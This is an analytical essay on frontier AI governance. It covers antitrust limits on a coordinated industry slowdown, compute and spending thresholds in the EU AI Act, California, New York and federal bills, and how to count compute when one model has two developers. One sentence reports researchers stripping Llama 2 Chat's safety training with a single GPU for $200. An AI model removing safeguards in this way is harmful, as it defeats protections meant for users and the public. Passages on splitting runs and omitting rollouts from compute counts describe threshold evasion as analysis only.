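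The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the same day, 12 September. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competitors may not jointly decide to improve their products more slowly, because customers then get less for their money. As further evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

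Public statements of support alone do not prove that the companies agreed on anything specific, but the lawsuit points to a real difficulty with joint limits on the size of training runs. Such limits would restrict how much competitors invest in better products, and American courts are usually suspicious of agreements to limit output or innovation, whatever the motive. Sharing information about a dangerous fault, or agreeing on a common safety test, restricts competition much less.

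Amodei recognised the problem and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The industry seems to have asked for more than Amodei did. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

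The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption because the companies could use it to collude. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

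A leading company stands to gain from a slowdown, since a limit that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve its lead. This is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the limit, but it does not show that Amodei's warning is insincere or wrong.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The seven answers it quotes differ mainly on how much existing law allows.

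- Several experts think courts can separate real safety cooperation from a cartel. They would use the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits for competition.
- Some suggest that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission in advance and ask for an opinion. One adds that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors.
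- One doubts that courts may count safety as a benefit at all, and cites the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision. In that 1978 case, engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would endanger the public, and the court rejected the defence.
- One would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.
- Another thinks developers have shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public, and prefers regulation that applies before models are released.

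The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts itself and does not say how many answered, so their views may not represent the profession. Still, the experts largely agree with the lawyer Miller, who argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The engineers' case suggests that a joint limit on training would be much riskier legally than common tests or shared incident reports. Companies that want such a limit would face less legal risk if the government imposed it.

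At the end of September, the White House chose voluntary commitments instead. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended a meeting on an accord that calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may make inspection easier, but by this description it does not slow the companies down.

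Even a legal agreement among the four companies in the lawsuit would not bind Moonshot or other Chinese developers. At their current pace, those developers could reach the American companies' present level in about three months, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. They might then progress more slowly, because they have less compute and partly learn from the leaders' methods and models. The time gained by a slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether they can advance without newer American work to learn from. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips, which would limit how fast they could advance.

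### Whether falling costs defeat control

Better chips and methods make each ability cheaper to reproduce, so a rule based on compute cannot contain an ability forever, but it can still cover the first systems to have it. Sastry and colleagues note that reaching a fixed level of ability takes less compute each year, while reaching the frontier takes more. The largest runs therefore remain visible even as older abilities spread.

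The time between the first system and the first one that escapes inspection can be estimated. Suppose a regulator inspects every run that costs more than $100 million, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $490 million, as Grok 4 did:

Years until the ability escapes inspection = log(490 ÷ 100) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If the cost falls 15-fold a year, developers could reproduce the ability without inspection after about seven months. This would take 17 months at the slowest rate of improvement in Epoch AI's range and a little over four at the fastest. After three years at the 15-fold rate, reproducing the ability would cost about $145,000, which a university group could afford. A more expensive first run gives governments more time, about 15 months at the same rate if the first model had cost $2.9 billion.

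Before cheaper copies of a new system appear, a government can find out what the system can do and prepare for them. If a model is good at finding software faults, for example, its developer could help other companies fix faults in their own software before attackers have an equally good model. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the compute that governments can control to defend against the compute they cannot.

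A developer can end this period early by publishing the model's weights, which lets others change the model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Some specialised systems never need a large run. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under a five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Inspecting only the most expensive runs would miss a dangerous system of that size.

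### Runs spread over many sites

Another objection is that developers could split a run among many data centres, each too small to attract attention. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that training on very large numbers of scattered chips was technically infeasible, but warned that better methods could change this.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide than pretraining. In pretraining, the chips normally have to exchange large amounts of data after every update. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate rollouts, and they can work separately as long as they regularly receive new parameters, even with some delay.

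Reinforcement learning can be spread across several sites. Cursor trained Composer 2 on GPUs in three regions, and Leela Zero's volunteers had earlier generated games on their own GPUs. But distance still causes problems, as SpaceX reportedly found when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Composer 2 also started from a model that Moonshot had already pretrained, so it does not show that a developer could spread the whole training process across sites.

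Dividing a run among several sites makes each site harder to notice but does not reduce the total chip-hours. If one company rents all the chips from a single provider, the provider can add up the use across sites, as it does for the bill. If the company rents from several providers, each sees only part of the run, and a regulator would have to combine their records. A developer that owns all of its sites has no provider to report on it, so the regulator would need chip sales records or inspectors inside the company.

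## Laws triggered by computing or spending

A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, a simple test for who has to obey it. Without one, a duty to hire safety auditors would apply to every student who trains a small network. The test also has to be usable early, because developers must know their duties before anyone has examined the finished model.

Lawmakers have used training compute, spending and company size to decide when a law applies. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train one model. Spending thresholds cover either one training run or all of a company's AI development. Company size is usually measured by revenue.

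| Law or bill | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 since its amendment | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
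| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties based on revenue and spending | In committee; one sponsor has since published a revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | "Most advanced" AI | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" AI | Discussion draft |

Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every computing threshold in the table. Pretraining the base model of DeepSeek-R1 took 2.7 million GPU-hours, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP assuming 25% utilisation. That is below all the thresholds and about a quarter of the European one.

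### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

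When a model reaches the threshold, or its provider expects it to, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The provider must include its estimate of the compute and the method behind it. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) offers two methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

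A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider. Under the guidelines' indicative test, this happens if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the model it came from, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by distilling a large model into a small one.

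### From dollars to revenue in California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set thresholds for both compute and cost. A California State Assembly analysis of one version describes a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud compute when training began. Using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created another covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

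Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 53 has no spending test. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have additional duties.

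New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute to train (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*).

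The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 still contained these spending tests. By then she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace them, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The 2026 amendment defines large developers as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

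The change makes little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which both tests cover. It matters for a developer that spends heavily before it has many customers, and for one that distils a strong model cheaply. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four colleagues, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

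| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework and have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Give a licensed outside organisation continuous access |

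The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. The lowest tier has no revenue floor, and the post welcomes this for closing what it calls the "Ilya loophole". The name presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, from June, exempted any developer with revenue below $50 million, a floor that the state laws do not have.

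The July bill only partly closes the loophole. Its upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory could spend $10 billion without earning anything and still have only the lightest duties.

The bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill targeted. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither Trahan's revised version nor its two rival bills override stronger state laws.

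According to Senator Adam Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the MONITOR Act covers the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development and would require developers of such models to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. Its sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models". Neither announcement gives a figure for compute, spending or revenue. Because these duties are heavy, the definition of "frontier" will determine much of the bills' cost to smaller developers.

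### One model with two developers

All of these rules are easiest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish, which is no longer always the case. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Suppose a company, Alder, pretrains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. Another company, Birch, downloads them and adds 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but neither company used 10²⁶ alone. At 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, Birch's part takes 197 million GPU-hours and costs $393 million. Birch has yearly revenue of $300 million and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years.

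| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, the version above | Not covered | Covered if Alder's compute counts |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Frontier developer if Alder's compute counts, but not a large one |
| RAISE Act as signed | Not covered | Large developer if Alder's compute counts |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not covered | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not covered | Large frontier developer if Alder's compute counts |

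The answer is clearest under European law, provided both companies offer their models in the EU. Alder's pretraining used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Birch used 175% of the original compute for its changes, far above the one-third threshold, so it becomes the provider of a new model. Birch's own compute also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so it passes that threshold whether or not Alder's compute counts towards its total.

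In the United States, whether Birch is covered depends on that question. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that both states count the original training run and later training "applied to a preceding foundation model". The July FRONTIER Act has similar wording and names reinforcement learning. On the most natural reading, the model's total includes Alder's pretraining, and Birch is covered because it trained the model past 10²⁶ operations.

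But the FRONTIER Act also defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. Birch could argue that it used only 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Alder could hardly qualify either, since it finished its own run well below 10²⁶ and had no part in what followed. If a court accepted Birch's argument, the model would be above the threshold but have no frontier developer.

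Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, host, license or build applications on others' models as outside the RAISE Act. Birch could not rely on this usual exemption because it changed the model's parameters, and used more compute to do so than Alder had used to create them.

SB 1047's separate rule for fine-tuning would not have applied to Birch, because it covered only changes to a model that was already a covered model, and Alder's was too small. The two newest federal bills would apply to Birch if their definitions of a frontier model include one built on another company's weights. The MONITOR Act would then require Birch to get approval to release its model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in its offices.

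### Whether rollouts count

Whether Birch crosses the American threshold also depends on what counts as training. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as learning from it. If the model learned from every token it generated, a quarter of Birch's compute, or 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, went into producing rollouts. Excluding that compute lowers the combined total to 9.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold.

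The European guidelines come closest to settling whether rollouts count. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including compute used to generate synthetic data. Rollouts fit that description, so they should count. Groups of attempts that all earn the same score are less clear, because a provider could argue that they didn't contribute to any update.

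The FRONTIER Act's definition includes "computing for" reinforcement learning. It does not mention rollouts, but reinforcement learning cannot happen without them, so excluding them would be a strained reading. The compute used by a second model to score the rollouts is harder to classify. So is the compute used to answer customers when the developer later trains on those answers, because the same operations both served customers and produced training data.

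Birch can calculate its FLOP by counting tokens, but an outsider who knows only the 197 million GPU-hours has to guess the utilisation. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume in their main text, Birch's share would be between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With Alder's compute added, the total would be between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator could not tell from the cloud bill whether the model is above the threshold.

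Compute thresholds also leave out experiments, because experiments train other models. A developer could carry out fifty runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without incurring any obligations under the American laws, even though the runs together would use nine times Grok 4's estimated total compute.

### Whose price the law uses

A spending test covers some of what a FLOP count does not, but its result depends on how efficiently a developer uses its hardware. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $90 million at 25% utilisation and $225 million at 10%. A simple $100 million trigger would therefore exempt the more efficient developer and cover the less efficient one, even if their models were equally capable.

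The same run can also cost less for a company that owns its chips than for one that rents them. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a renter $225 million. A company such as Google, which may pay about a quarter as much to use its own chips, would spend roughly $56 million. A law with a $100 million threshold based on actual spending would cover the renter but might not cover the owner. SB 1047 avoided this by applying the market price of cloud compute to everyone.

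Market prices vary, however. In July 2026, an hour on an H100 cost between $1.38 and $11.06, so Birch's run would cost between $271 million and $2.2 billion. The bill called for the average market price, as reasonably assessed by the developer.

The $100 million test would rarely have exempted anyone at first. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than $100 million only if an H100-hour costs less than 89 cents. If the price starts at $2 and chips improve at their usual rate, it would take about two years for the same computing power to become that cheap. The cost test was therefore useful mainly for later, when many more companies could afford 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule based on compute alone would gradually cover all of them unless someone raised the threshold.

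The July FRONTIER Act counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, including experiments and probably researchers' pay, whether the accounts record it at once or spread it over several years. Buying chips therefore counts for much more than renting them. For GPT-4's final run, it would have counted for about ten times as much. A buyer could subtract the share used for other purposes, such as serving customers, but the bill does not explain how to divide the price of a chip used for both development and other work.

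Spending and revenue tests also have to account for parent companies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines affiliates as companies that "directly or indirectly" control the developer, are under its control or share an owner with it. Google's revenue therefore counts toward DeepMind's, and SpaceX's has counted toward Cursor's since August. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is probably too small to give it control. The July FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a direct parent. That looks like a drafting error, but a subsidiary with low revenue of its own could try to use it.

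### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They propose using compute only to pick out models to examine more closely, and basing decisions about safety measures mainly on tests of a model's capabilities. Compute suits the first task because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and a developer can easily estimate it before training starts. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but developers can't run them before the model exists.

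Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind if the first duty is light, such as sending a notification. The EU's rebuttable presumption works roughly this way. Missed models are a bigger problem. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the computing needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below even the European threshold in just over a year. Only a rule like the Commission's power to designate individual models can then cover models with that ability.

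The July FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds every two years and take better algorithms into account. But they could only raise the thresholds, which would exempt more models, and not lower them.

Lower thresholds also have opponents. In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that classed models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Falling costs support his view that the threshold would cover more companies over time. If chips keep improving at the usual rate, the rental cost of 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would fall from about $22 million to $3 million in five years. The harm to start-ups would depend on what the law required of them. Filling in a form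 would be a small burden, but an approval process could delay their products by months.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to frontier companies, identified by features such as their spending on AI research and development, rather than to individual models. Much of what can go wrong depends on how well a company protects its model weights, what it lets unreleased models do internally, and whether its managers listen to warnings. Most research compute also goes into experiments that aren't counted in any single model's total.

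A company-based rule would make the case of Alder and Birch much simpler. If Birch's spending brought it under the law, nobody would have to decide whose pretraining to include or whether rollouts counted as training. Spending and revenue, unlike FLOP, also appear in audited accounts.

The main weakness of a spending test is that a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax would spend about $760 million on research compute and staff in three years, too little to reach the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, yet developers with modest budgets can follow the leaders closely. A bank or a retailer might spend a billion dollars on AI without training anything near the frontier. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the spending test, as the July bill does, even though keeping it brings back the dispute over Alder's compute.

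Revenue is a weaker company test than spending. A laboratory may train a dangerous model years before it earns much revenue, and a developer that gives away its model weights may never earn much. Spending follows the size of the research effort more closely, as long as the law specifies how to treat chips that a company owns.

The SAFE AI Act would make it more important to count compute accurately. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit. A developer that leaves rollouts out of its count may avoid some paperwork under SB 53, but under a limit on compute, the same omission would let it train a larger model than the law allows.
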